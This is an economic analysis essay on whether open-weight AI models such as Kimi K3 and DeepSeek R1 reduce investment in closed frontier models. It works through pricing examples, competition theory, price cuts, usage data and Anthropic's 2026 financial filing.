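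Suppose the laboratory has 10 million customers and is planning for the next 12 months. Each customer values the open model at $10 a month, the laboratory's current model at $16 and the upgrade at $22. The laboratory can charge $6 a month for the current model, which brings in $720 million over the year, or $12 for the upgrade, which brings in $1.44 billion. Upgrading adds $720 million in revenue, so a training run that costs $600 million is worthwhile.

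Now suppose the open model is worth $14 instead of $10. The laboratory can charge only $2 for its current model and $8 for the upgrade. Either way, it earns $480 million a year less than before, but the upgrade still brings in $6 more per customer each month, or $720 million a year. An open model that is worse than the laboratory's current one lowers the price of both models by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gain from upgrading.

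The result changes if the open model overtakes the laboratory's current one. Suppose an open model worth $18 appears after month 4. A laboratory that hasn't upgraded earns $240 million in the first four months and then nothing, because nobody pays for a $16 model when an $18 model is free. A laboratory that has upgraded earns $480 million in the first four months. It can then charge only $4 and earns another $320 million over the remaining eight months, for a total of $800 million. Upgrading adds only $560 million, so the $600 million training run is no longer profitable.

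| Best open model | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Added by upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $10 all year | $720 million | $1,440 million | $720 million |
| Worth $14 all year | $240 million | $960 million | $720 million |
| Rises from $10 to $18 after month 4 | $240 million | $800 million | $560 million |
| Rises from $10 to $22 after month 4 | $240 million | $480 million | $240 million |

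The open model is worth $2 a month more than the laboratory's current model, and that difference, multiplied by 10 million customers and eight months, is the missing $160 million. Once the open model is worth $16 a month, the current model earns nothing, so any further improvement in the open model reduces only the revenue from the upgrade.

The decision to upgrade therefore depends heavily on when the laboratory expects the $18 model to appear, and how certain it is. If the model appeared after month 9 instead of month 4, upgrading would add $660 million and the training run would be profitable. The break-even point is month 6. A laboratory that saw a 50% chance of the model appearing after month 4 would still expect to gain $640 million from upgrading, and would drop the upgrade only if it thought the chance was above 75%. A credible announcement of an open model can thus affect a rival's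 plans before the model is released.

### What the model implies

Taylor concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. But even when incentives don't change, an open model can slow a laboratory down by reducing the money it has for training. When the open model is worth $14, the laboratory's revenue from its current model falls from $720 million to $240 million, which is no longer enough to pay for a $600 million training run. The run is still a good investment, and well-informed investors with money to spare would fund it. If investors are nervous or short of cash, the laboratory has to wait. This is Lambert's point about reinvested profit, and it applies even to open models that never catch up with the laboratory's current one.

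Newcomers are easier to discourage than established laboratories. A company with no model has no existing revenue to lose, so all the revenue from a $22 model would be a gain. If it would be the only closed developer, that revenue is $1.44 billion when the open model is worth $10, $960 million when it is worth $14, and $480 million when it is worth $18. If a first model costs $1 billion to develop, the $14 open model keeps the newcomer out but does not change an established laboratory's plans to upgrade.

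Ball's argument also weakens as the expected value of the next model rises, which limits how far it can help with superintelligence. Suppose the laboratory thinks its next model will be worth $100 a month to each customer instead of $22. The upgrade then adds about $10 billion. An open model worth $18 that appears after month 4 still takes away only $160 million, less than 2% of the gain. A laboratory that expects automated research to produce an extraordinarily valuable model won't be put off by a free model slightly better than its current one. It would be put off only if it expected an open version of the extraordinary model to follow soon after. The threat of lost profits is therefore likely to discourage developers least when they believe they are close to an intelligence explosion, which is when a slowdown would matter most.

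Some customers would already pay much more for a slightly more capable model. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that for a large share of the work he gives to AI, he would pay ten times as much for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as for the models a step below them.

Taylor's economic model also assumes that all customers are alike and that only one company trains closed models, and it ignores the cost of running a model. With several closed laboratories, a customer's best alternative may be another closed model, in which case a weaker open model changes nothing. Taylor also says that open models might make closed ones easier to train, which would speed up frontier development.

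### Competition can spur innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages or discourages innovation. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less reason to invent than a company in a competitive market. Part of the monopolist's profit from an invention replaces profit it was already making, whereas a company that earns no profit on its current product gains the full profit from the invention. By this reasoning, open models that eliminate the profit on today's closed models could give the makers of those closed models more reason to build new ones.

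Arrow's result concerned cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas an AI laboratory is mostly trying to make a better one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the result can reverse for new products. In one of its models, if the new product is better, a monopolist that sells the old one has more reason to introduce it than a company whose rival sells the old one. The rival would cut the old product's price to keep its customers, but the monopolist has no reason to undercut its own new product. Open-weight models look more like the rival's product, since any company with enough chips can host them and compete on price.

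The best-known attempt to reconcile the two views is *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which studied the patents that British companies took out in the US. It found an inverted U, in which companies innovate more as competition increases from a low level but innovate less as it increases beyond some point. The paper's explanation depends on how close the competitors are. When two companies are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A company well behind has less to gain, because catching up would only bring it into the same fierce competition.

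The leading AI laboratories are only a few months apart, so under this theory an open model could push them to innovate more. Weaker developers might stop training their own models and build on the open one instead. Aghion and colleagues also predict that companies under pressure from debt may innovate more, especially if competition is weak. A laboratory that has promised to pay for several new data centers might therefore respond to lower margins by releasing its next model sooner.

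This seems to contradict Taylor, who found that open models can never increase the incentive to upgrade. In Taylor's analysis, an open model reduces the profits from the next closed model at least as much as those from the current one. Aghion and colleagues reach a different result because, in their theory, competition reduces the profits from the current product more, which makes getting ahead more attractive.

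The open release in the earlier example made the training run a bad investment, but under a different assumption it can make the run a much better one. Suppose the upgrade can do valuable work that no open model can do, and customers who need that work would pay $12 a month for it whatever else was free. When the $18 open model appears after month 4, a laboratory that has not upgraded earns only $240 million over the year, while one that has upgraded earns the full $1.44 billion. Upgrading therefore adds $1.2 billion, compared with $720 million if the open model had never improved.

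The effect on profits depends largely on whether customers will accept a free open model in place of the next frontier model. Many probably will for routine programming, but they may still pay for the frontier model when only the best model can finish the work, such as a week-long research project. In that case, open models could discourage laboratories from investing in routine abilities and push them towards the most advanced ones, which also matter most for automated research.

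The case that competition speeds up development is stronger when laboratories are racing for a single large prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research, knowing that arriving early makes them more likely to win a commercial prize. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. Open weights could therefore speed up development if they brought more companies into the race. (Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down if all of them published everything at once, but a release by one company is very different.) The laboratories in the model care only about the final outcome, not about what customers pay them along the way, so the model can't show whether lost revenue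 would outweigh the incentive to win the prize.

Kristian Stout replies to Ball more directly in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Stout argues that free substitutes are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, and that customers who switch have decided the frontier isn't worth the extra price, which is simply competition. Stout thinks Ball cannot plausibly claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

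But both can be true, because a model can be extremely valuable to the people who use it while its developer receives too little of that value to pay for the next one. In the example, the upgrade is worth $22 a month to each customer all year, but the laboratory can charge $12 for only four months and $4 after that. If customers do switch, Stout has shown only that they would not mind the slowdown, not that Ball is wrong about speed. Their choices also don't settle how fast AI should advance, because the price of a model doesn't include the risks it imposes on everyone else.

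### Free weights still cost money to run

Open weights save a company the cost of research and training, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run the model. Kimi K3's price per token, for example, was 40% below GPT-5.6 Sol's for input and 50% below for output, but K3 used about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Taboga reports that the whole set cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. K3 also produced tokens less than half as fast. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gave a smaller difference in July, $0.94 per task for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

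These figures show that K3 was not free, but they don't by themselves rescue the closed laboratories' profits. Running costs are easy to add to Taylor's model. Suppose it costs a customer $4 a month to run the $10 open model. The customer is then only $6 a month better off for using it, so the laboratory can charge up to $10 for its $16 model instead of $6. But if the laboratory's model also costs $4 to run, the laboratory still keeps only $6. In general it keeps

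f(y) − f(x) + (cost of running the open model − cost of running its own)

Only the difference in running costs matters. If customers pay $10 a month, a laboratory keeps $7 per customer when its model costs $3 to run, and $5 when it costs $5. Ball's critics therefore need to show that closed laboratories run their models more cheaply than other companies run open ones.

In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic and OpenAI probably have a cost advantage over their competitors. They serve very large numbers of customers, and their models need fewer tokens to reach a right answer. They also have months to reduce the cost of serving each new level of capability before competitors reach it, and they can use their best models to help.

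Thompson gives the example of a commodity, a product that is the same whoever sells it. Three suppliers can each make 10 units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at $20. The price can't fall below $20, because the supplier with the highest costs would stop producing and the other two could not meet demand. The supplier with the lowest costs makes a profit of $100, the next makes $50, and the third makes nothing. AI that is good enough for routine work is starting to resemble a commodity, and a laboratory with low costs could make money on it even if an open model did the work equally well.

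The example shows how a laboratory could survive, but not that it could keep advancing the frontier at the same speed. The market price does not reflect research costs. If the cheapest supplier needed $120 to develop its next product, it could not afford to, despite having the best business of the three. Thompson argues in Stratechery that volume could solve this problem. He expects companies' spending on AI services to grow much faster than training costs, so that even small margins would pay for the next training run. This is plausible if customers keep finding new uses for AI agents, but it is a forecast, and high training costs make it harder to achieve.

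A shortage of chips also protected closed laboratories in July 2026. Customers wanted more AI than the available chips could supply, which let Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than their costs. Companies that hosted open models needed the same scarce chips, so they could not undercut Anthropic and OpenAI by much. If chips become plentiful, these hosts will be able to serve far more customers at lower prices, and open models may put more pressure on closed laboratories' margins than they did in their first months. Thompson thinks the leading laboratories would still do well, because lower prices would bring them much more business.

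Customers also pay for things other than the model itself. Taboga mentions software bundled with other products, trusted contracts, private data and the trouble of switching suppliers. A bank that has connected a closed model to its records and had its lawyers approve the contract may keep using that model even when a free one becomes slightly better. Thompson similarly says that users of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, tend to stay with the one they started with.

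These advantages weaken the third step of Ball's argument, that a free model limits what a closed developer can charge. They don't remove that limit, because customers would still leave if the price were high enough. Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from some AI companies to others instead of eliminating them. That shift could still slow the frontier, because a cloud company that earns more from hosting open models may not want to spend the money on training a better one.

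### Companies that gain from cheap models

Chip makers have a reason to want cheaper AI models. Chips and models are what economists call complements: people use them together, so a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Suppose a hospital has $100 to spend on AI, and each unit of work costs $100, with $60 going to the model's developer and $40 to chips. If competition from open models cuts the developer's share to $10, each unit costs $50 and the hospital can buy two. The developer now receives $20 instead of $60, but spending on chips has doubled to $80. A chip maker could spend some of this additional revenue on developing open models and still be better off.

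Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already publishes a family of models called Nemotron. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as between open-weight and open-source, because Nvidia also releases much, but not all, of the training data. Cloud companies have a similar motive, since they rent computing power to people who run open models.

Open-source software is the usual precedent. The free operating system Linux does many of the same things as Windows and macOS, and Stout notes that it became the foundation of Android and of much of the cloud industry. Companies made money on products built around it. *Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball on Substack, points out that Google, Microsoft and Meta have all developed programming languages and given them away, and that none had trouble raising capital as a result.

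The cost of a frontier model makes these comparisons less reassuring. A company can develop a programming language with a modest team of engineers and use it for decades, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and soon needs a successor. Zhang and colleagues found that on one marketplace such a model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. A sponsor would have to pay again for each generation. Mowshowitz accepts that large companies often provide open software, as Google does with Android, but doubts that this would make financial sense at the current level of investment in AI. A chip maker would also have to share the benefit with its competitors, whose chips can run the same free model.

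Evidence on which companies publish their models supports the same conclusion. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that large technology companies are more likely than others to open a language model, but that a company is less likely to do so the further its model is ahead of competitors'. Ball similarly claims that Chinese developers publish their models partly because they are behind and know that few people would pay for second-best models from China. If so, a sponsor might pay generously for a model that follows the frontier but keep a model that leads it closed. This is close to what Ball's argument requires, because strong free models would keep pushing down closed laboratories' prices while the companies that paid for them would not replace the lost investment in the frontier.

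Publishing a model may still earn its developer enough to pay for a better one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and paid access to K3 after other companies began to host it. Those companies' data centers would spread the model much further than Moonshot's own chips could. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. They think the developer recovers the rest later, by using what outside developers learn from adapting the model to improve its next one.

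To make this estimate, Jamison and Yu infer the costs and later benefits of openness from how open each company chose to be, assuming that each chose what was best for it. If some companies published their models for prestige or misjudged the returns, the later benefits may be smaller than estimated. Even so, an open developer that does earn its money back could keep investing while closed competitors cut back, and the frontier would then slow by less than the closed competitors' losses suggest.

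### Governments and "full AI communism"

Governments can pay for AI even if nobody expects to profit from it. Ball thinks one probable outcome of a world dominated by open-weight models is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as "digital public infrastructure". If companies can't make money from frontier models, only the state is left to pay for them. While Ball worked in the US government, supporters of faster AI development lobbied for a federally funded data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups would have trained models there at a subsidy and given them away. According to Ball, the lobbyists said AI could not progress any other way (onusoz reposted the full text).

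Stout replies that a commodity is not communism. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A lighthouse is the traditional example, and a file of model weights comes close. But private companies and volunteers supply many public goods, including most open-source software. Lambert, who agrees with Ball about investment, also thought the comparison with communism didn't fit, and blamed much of the angry reaction on Ball's using the word without explaining it.

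Ball attributes the plan for publicly provided AI to China. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a July speech, but in the passage that Stratechery quotes, he does not say that the state should supply the models. Thompson sees an ordinary commercial motive in Xi's call, similar to the chip maker's. China is strong in robotics and other physical industries, which will benefit if AI models are cheap and widely available.

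The replies show that open models need not lead to state provision. They don't show that private sponsors would pay for frontier models, which cost far more than Linux. Ball's conclusion also assumes that governments would step in when private money ran short. If they chose not to, the frontier would advance more slowly on the remaining private investment, without state provision.

If governments did step in, AI might not slow down, so Ball's two claims are in tension. Taylor's formula describes what customers will pay for a better model, but a government may want one for different reasons. If it believes that the first country to get far enough ahead will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, it will pay for a frontier model that no customer would buy. Open models don't weaken this motive, and may strengthen it by giving rival countries a better starting point. A federal data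 center costing hundreds of billions of dollars could easily make up for a fall in private investment.

Public funding could also be slower, since legislatures have to approve budgets and can attach safety conditions to them. A single public program would be easier to pause than several competing companies. The speed of the frontier would depend on what politicians wanted from AI, which could be caution or a race with another country.

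A government could even use free models to harm a foreign industry. Thompson thinks China gains from weakening the American laboratories, and trade law calls selling goods abroad below cost "dumping". Stout doubts that this describes open-weight models, because a company that drives out competitors with low prices has to raise prices later to recover its losses, and it can't do that with weights it has already given away. This is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot had such a plan, but it is less convincing about a state, which might accept the losses to weaken the American AI industry.

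## Whether strong open models have reduced investment

AI spending kept rising after the releases of the two open models that alarmed investors most, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If strong open models deter investment, some effect should have appeared then. Open models took a growing share of AI use, and closed laboratories cut many of their prices in the summer of 2026, but there is no clear sign that any laboratory shrank or delayed a training run because of an open model.

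### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that more efficient models would reduce demand for chips and data centers, according to Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

The investors who sold Nvidia shares were reacting to how few chips R1 seemed to need, whereas Dean Ball expects free models to reduce the profits from closed ones. An equally efficient closed model would have given investors the same reason to sell. Since R1 was both cheap to train and free to download, the fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't show how much R1's openness mattered.

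Spending did not fall afterwards. About a week after the crash, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centers and the machines in them. It spent about $91 billion, and in February 2026 it planned to spend at least $175 billion that year. Ji and Pedone cite an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that the largest technology companies could together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

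These figures are strong evidence against the fear that efficiency would shrink demand for chips. They are a weaker test of Ball's argument, because Alphabet can pay for data centers with its advertising profits, which R1 did not threaten. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on what investors expect AI models themselves to earn.

### The market reaction to Kimi K3

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 1.4% the day after Moonshot announced K3. Technology shares were already falling, and Steve Hou of the research company Silicon Data told Ji and Pedone that investors had long worried about rising capital spending and circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. K3 therefore explains only part of a fairly small fall. But Hou also raised Ball's concern that open models catching up would force the frontier laboratories to lower their prices.

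Chip makers' shares fell too, although K3 was arguably good for their business. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) pointed out that running the most capable version takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In August, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion, though most of that quarter came before K3's release.

Shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, also fell sharply. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* reports that Goldman Sachs blamed concerns about prices and about how long any Chinese developer could stay ahead. Both companies publish open models, so a strong open model can evidently frighten investors in other open developers as well as closed ones.

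OpenAI and Anthropic, whose share prices would have been the most useful test of Ball's argument, were still private companies in July. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* argued that their valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Yet investors did not lose interest in Anthropic. In early November, *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, gave a market estimate of about $1.5 trillion for the company, or roughly 22 times its annualized revenue.

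Investors were also interested in open developers. In August DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Its revenue for the first seven months of the year was only $70.7 million, so the valuation was about 600 times its annualized revenue. If open models drive money away from closed laboratories, some of it may be invested in open ones instead.

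### The price cuts of summer 2026

Closed laboratories were considering lower prices before K3 appeared. On 11 June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was weighing large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. Earlier open models were already part of the competition. Semafor put the per-token price of Anthropic's Fable at roughly 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4, and some customers were saving up to 95% by using Fable-class models only for complex tasks.

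Two weeks after K3's launch, OpenAI cut the prices of the two cheaper models in its GPT-5.6 family. Three weeks later it cut the price of the best one, Sol, in a promotion running until at least 21 November.

| Model | Price at launch, per million input / output tokens | Reduced price | Date of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 30 July |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 30 July |
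| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 21 August |

K3 probably did not directly cause the largest cut, because at $3 and $15 it already cost more than Luna did at launch. Luna's closest open competitors were much cheaper models. DeepSeek released V4 Flash at about 28 cents per million output tokens the day after OpenAI's first cuts. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described a price war that also involved closed models from Google, Meta and SpaceX.

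OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead credits more efficient models and software, and does not give competition as a reason. It gives figures for two improvements that Sol helped to make. One cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and the other made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If both applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would reduce its cost by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.7). OpenAI listed other improvements without figures, so efficiency may explain more of the 80% cut than this. But OpenAI could have kept the savings as profit, and competition is usually why companies pass savings on to customers.

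Competition from K3 is a more plausible explanation for the price cut to Sol, because the two models were close in price and roughly comparable in ability. The new prices, listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), reduced K3's price advantage to 25% per token. The saving per task became even smaller. Before the cut, Taboga put K3's saving at 29% on a standard set of tests. If Sol used the same number of tokens, it would now cost 20% to 33% less than before, so K3 would save a customer at most 12% and might save nothing.

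But Sol also had a new closed competitor. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) noted that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol, so Opus 5 cost about the same as Sol until OpenAI cut Sol's price in August. Ars Technica still attributed the price war to customers leaving for cheaper Chinese models. Open models probably did contribute, but the dates and prices don't show how much.

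Some open developers were charging more. Moonshot's K3 had an average price of about $2.30 per million tokens, the highest yet for a Chinese model, compared with 90 cents for Zhipu's GLM 5.2. Moonshot was also asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3. A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge about 43% more to cover the same costs. If other developers obtain similar terms, open models will put less pressure on closed laboratories than free models would.

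### How much work has moved to open models

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) compiled these figures up to April 2026 and found that Chinese open-weight developers' share of tokens had grown from almost nothing to more than half in twelve months. Another compilation, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), shows closed models leading by 60% to 40% in March and open models leading by the same margin in mid-June. The compilations differ on when open models passed half, perhaps because they cover different groups of developers, but in both it happened before K3.

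Use of closed models on OpenRouter rose between March and June, even though their share of the total fell from 60% to 40%. Total use must therefore have grown by more than half in those three months. Over the year that Codesota studied, it grew about elevenfold.

Token shares also overstate how much spending has shifted to open models. According to Codesota, tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If open models handle 60% of tokens and closed tokens cost ten times as much, customers spend $60 on open models for every $400 on closed ones, so open models receive 13% of the money. At thirty times the price, open models receive less than 5%.

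OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts it at only 1–2% of global use and says its customers favor open models. But OpenRouter can't count the tokens that companies generate by running open models on their own computers.

Data on business spending show a smaller shift. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, found that 6.1% of its customers that buy AI were paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. In July, 43.5% were paying Anthropic and 39.7% OpenAI, and both shares had risen that month. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. These data are better evidence about revenue than token counts, but K3's weights had been available for only five days by the end of July.

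Some customers have switched from closed models, including two that Nolan describes. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The legal software company Harvey, which used to customize closed models, built a new one on K3 and said it did better than Fable 5 and Sol on complex legal work. These cases matter for Ball's argument because customers might have paid a high price for such demanding professional work. They also show that switching costs, which PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) considers Anthropic's main protection, don't stop every large customer from leaving.

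Kharazian also thinks Fable 5 has reached the limit of what businesses will pay for the best model. It accounted for only 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. If most customers won't pay extra for the best model, training a better one looks less attractive. But the other 88.6% went to Anthropic's cheaper models, which seem to have been Fable 5's main competitors. A laboratory can also recover the cost of a frontier model by using it to build the cheaper models that customers do buy.

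### Anthropic's accounts

The accounts Anthropic filed on 2 November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares, are the most detailed public evidence on a closed laboratory's finances after K3. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

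Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, so a price war should quickly show up in its revenue. Anthropic reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have been $17.6 billion and growth about 52%. Lower prices therefore explain roughly 5 points of a 97-point slowdown. This calculation leaves out customers who moved to another model and any extra use that the lower prices encouraged. Increased use added about ten times as much revenue as price cuts removed. OpenAI's Sam Altman was counting on this effect when he said that volume would let his company pay for training without large margins.

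The slowdown had several other causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, some customers objected to how long Anthropic kept their data when they used Fable, and OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. Business may also be slower in the summer. Most of these causes would have helped another closed laboratory at least as much as an open one.

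Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing power bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity secured for several years. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Open models do not explain this loss either, because a company that pays a premium to get computing power quickly has more demand than it can serve.

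Anthropic warns in the filing that distillation could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch similar ones at lower cost, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), which surveys the filing's passages on China. The warning could apply to open-weight models, but developers of closed models could distill Claude too. Anthropic did not say which competitors, if any, had led it to offer the discounts, though Nolan thinks the discounts may reflect competitors' price cuts.

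Anthropic had not stopped investing, despite any pressure it felt. It had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to 정, about $70 billion of this was due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The $70 billion was roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so for now it did not need high profits to pay for its next model.

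Spending under long contracts adjusts slowly to bad news, though, and Anthropic presumably signed many of these contracts before K3 came out. It will also use much of the capacity to serve customers rather than train models. The commitments show that the company and its lenders expected enormous growth, but not how much more Anthropic would have spent if no strong open model existed.

Competition may even be making Anthropic hurry. Mowshowitz describes the company's central plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its competitors if it fails. By Ball's argument, a company under pressure will invest less in the frontier. Anthropic's stated plan better fits the opposite prediction, that close competitors will invest more to get ahead of each other. But the plan concerns all competitors, and Anthropic might have had it even if none of them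 offered open models.

Semafor also raised the possibility that laboratories could stop selling access to their best models and use them to build their own software businesses. Nobody could then distill those models, and open models would compete with the laboratories' software products rather than with paid access to the models. If that worked, a laboratory could keep investing in frontier models even after open models had destroyed the market for paid access.

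### A weaker but much cheaper model

A clearly worse open model could still take revenue from a closed frontier model. Suppose the closed model succeeds at 85% of a customer's coding tasks and costs $10 an attempt, while the open model succeeds at 65% and costs $1.

A customer with 100 tasks could give them all to the closed model for $1,000, or try the open model first for $100 and send the 35 failures to the closed one for $350. If the closed model can do everything the open one can, the customer gets the same 85 tasks done for $450, and the closed model's developer receives $350 instead of $1,000. Software that automatically chooses a model for each task would make this easier, and Axios reports that a Qualcomm executive sees a lucrative market for it.

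The saving depends on recognizing failures cheaply. Automated tests can catch much faulty code, but a flawed legal memo might go unnoticed until it does harm. Suppose a customer must use one model for everything, and each failure costs $50 to repair. The closed model then costs $1,750 in total ($1,000 plus $750 for its 15 failures), while the open one costs $1,850 ($100 plus $1,750 for its 35). At these prices, the closed model is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than $45 to repair.

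Customers may therefore move easily checked work to open models and keep paying for the frontier where mistakes are expensive.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring how much open models have slowed investment requires knowing what companies would have spent without them. There is no unaffected laboratory or large market to use as a comparison, because K3 became available to almost everyone at once.

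Demand also grew very quickly over the same period. Suppose frontier research spending would have doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion without open models, and that open models reduced the second figure by a quarter. Spending would still have risen by 50%, to $150 billion, and an observer could not see the missing $50 billion. The rise in AI spending since R1 shows that open models did not reduce spending by more than demand increased it, but they may still have slowed its growth substantially.

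It is just as hard to tell how much open models have contributed to falling prices. Better chips and software reduce the cost of running a model, and competition between closed laboratories forces them to pass on some of the savings. Open models may add to this pressure.

A general fall in AI shares also would not show whether open models had reduced investment. Investors might doubt the returns on AI because of open models, but also because of high interest payments or slow adoption by customers. Whatever the cause, lower share prices would leave laboratories with less money to spend, and the resulting slowdown could look like an effect of open models.

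Better data could separate some of these causes. Laboratories could report what they spend on research and training separately from what they spend on chips to serve customers. Researchers could then see whether training budgets fell short of earlier plans after a strong open release, and whether the laboratories most exposed to open competition made larger cuts.

Prices for different kinds of work would also be useful evidence. If open models force prices down, closed laboratories' profit margins should fall most where open models are good substitutes. OpenAI's July price cuts loosely fit this pattern, since it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged. But efficiency gains or Google's cheap models could have produced the same pattern, so researchers would need to compare costs as well as prices. They would also need to know where departing customers went, because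 a customer who moves from Claude to a GPT model is still using a closed laboratory's model.

Share prices may provide the most direct test. Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. Once a closed laboratory's shares trade freely, researchers can compare how they and Nvidia's shares move in the hours after an unexpectedly strong open release. If investors share Ball's view of laboratory profits but expect cheap models to increase chip use, the laboratory's shares should fall while Nvidia's hold steady or rise. If both fall, investors are probably worried about AI demand in general, or about efficiency, as they were after R1. One release would prove little, since other news moves shares on the same day, but the pattern across a dozen releases could be informative.

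## How open release brings others closer to the frontier

Open models help other developers catch up, whether or not they have reduced investment. A developer behind the frontier can start from someone else's weights, copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs. If it has plenty of chips but no good model, it can run one that another company made. Some of this happens with closed models too.

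Computing power is the main thing followers lack. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient doesn't narrow that gap. To close it, followers need something that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

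### Weights as a starting point

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a *base model* with broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions. In post-training, developers use examples and trial and error to teach it to answer requests, reason through problems and work as an agent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the benefit of its pre-training for free and can add their own post-training.

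Post-training alone can improve a model a lot. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June under a permissive license, so another company with enough chips and skill could have started from them too.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people, whom it doesn't name, think China's progress in general comes from DeepSeek publishing a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese laboratories making up the remaining distance through post-training. They consider this more efficient than distillation. Their explanation doesn't fit Moonshot's Kimi K3 well. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion, and the two differ in design,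 so Moonshot almost certainly pre-trained K3 itself.

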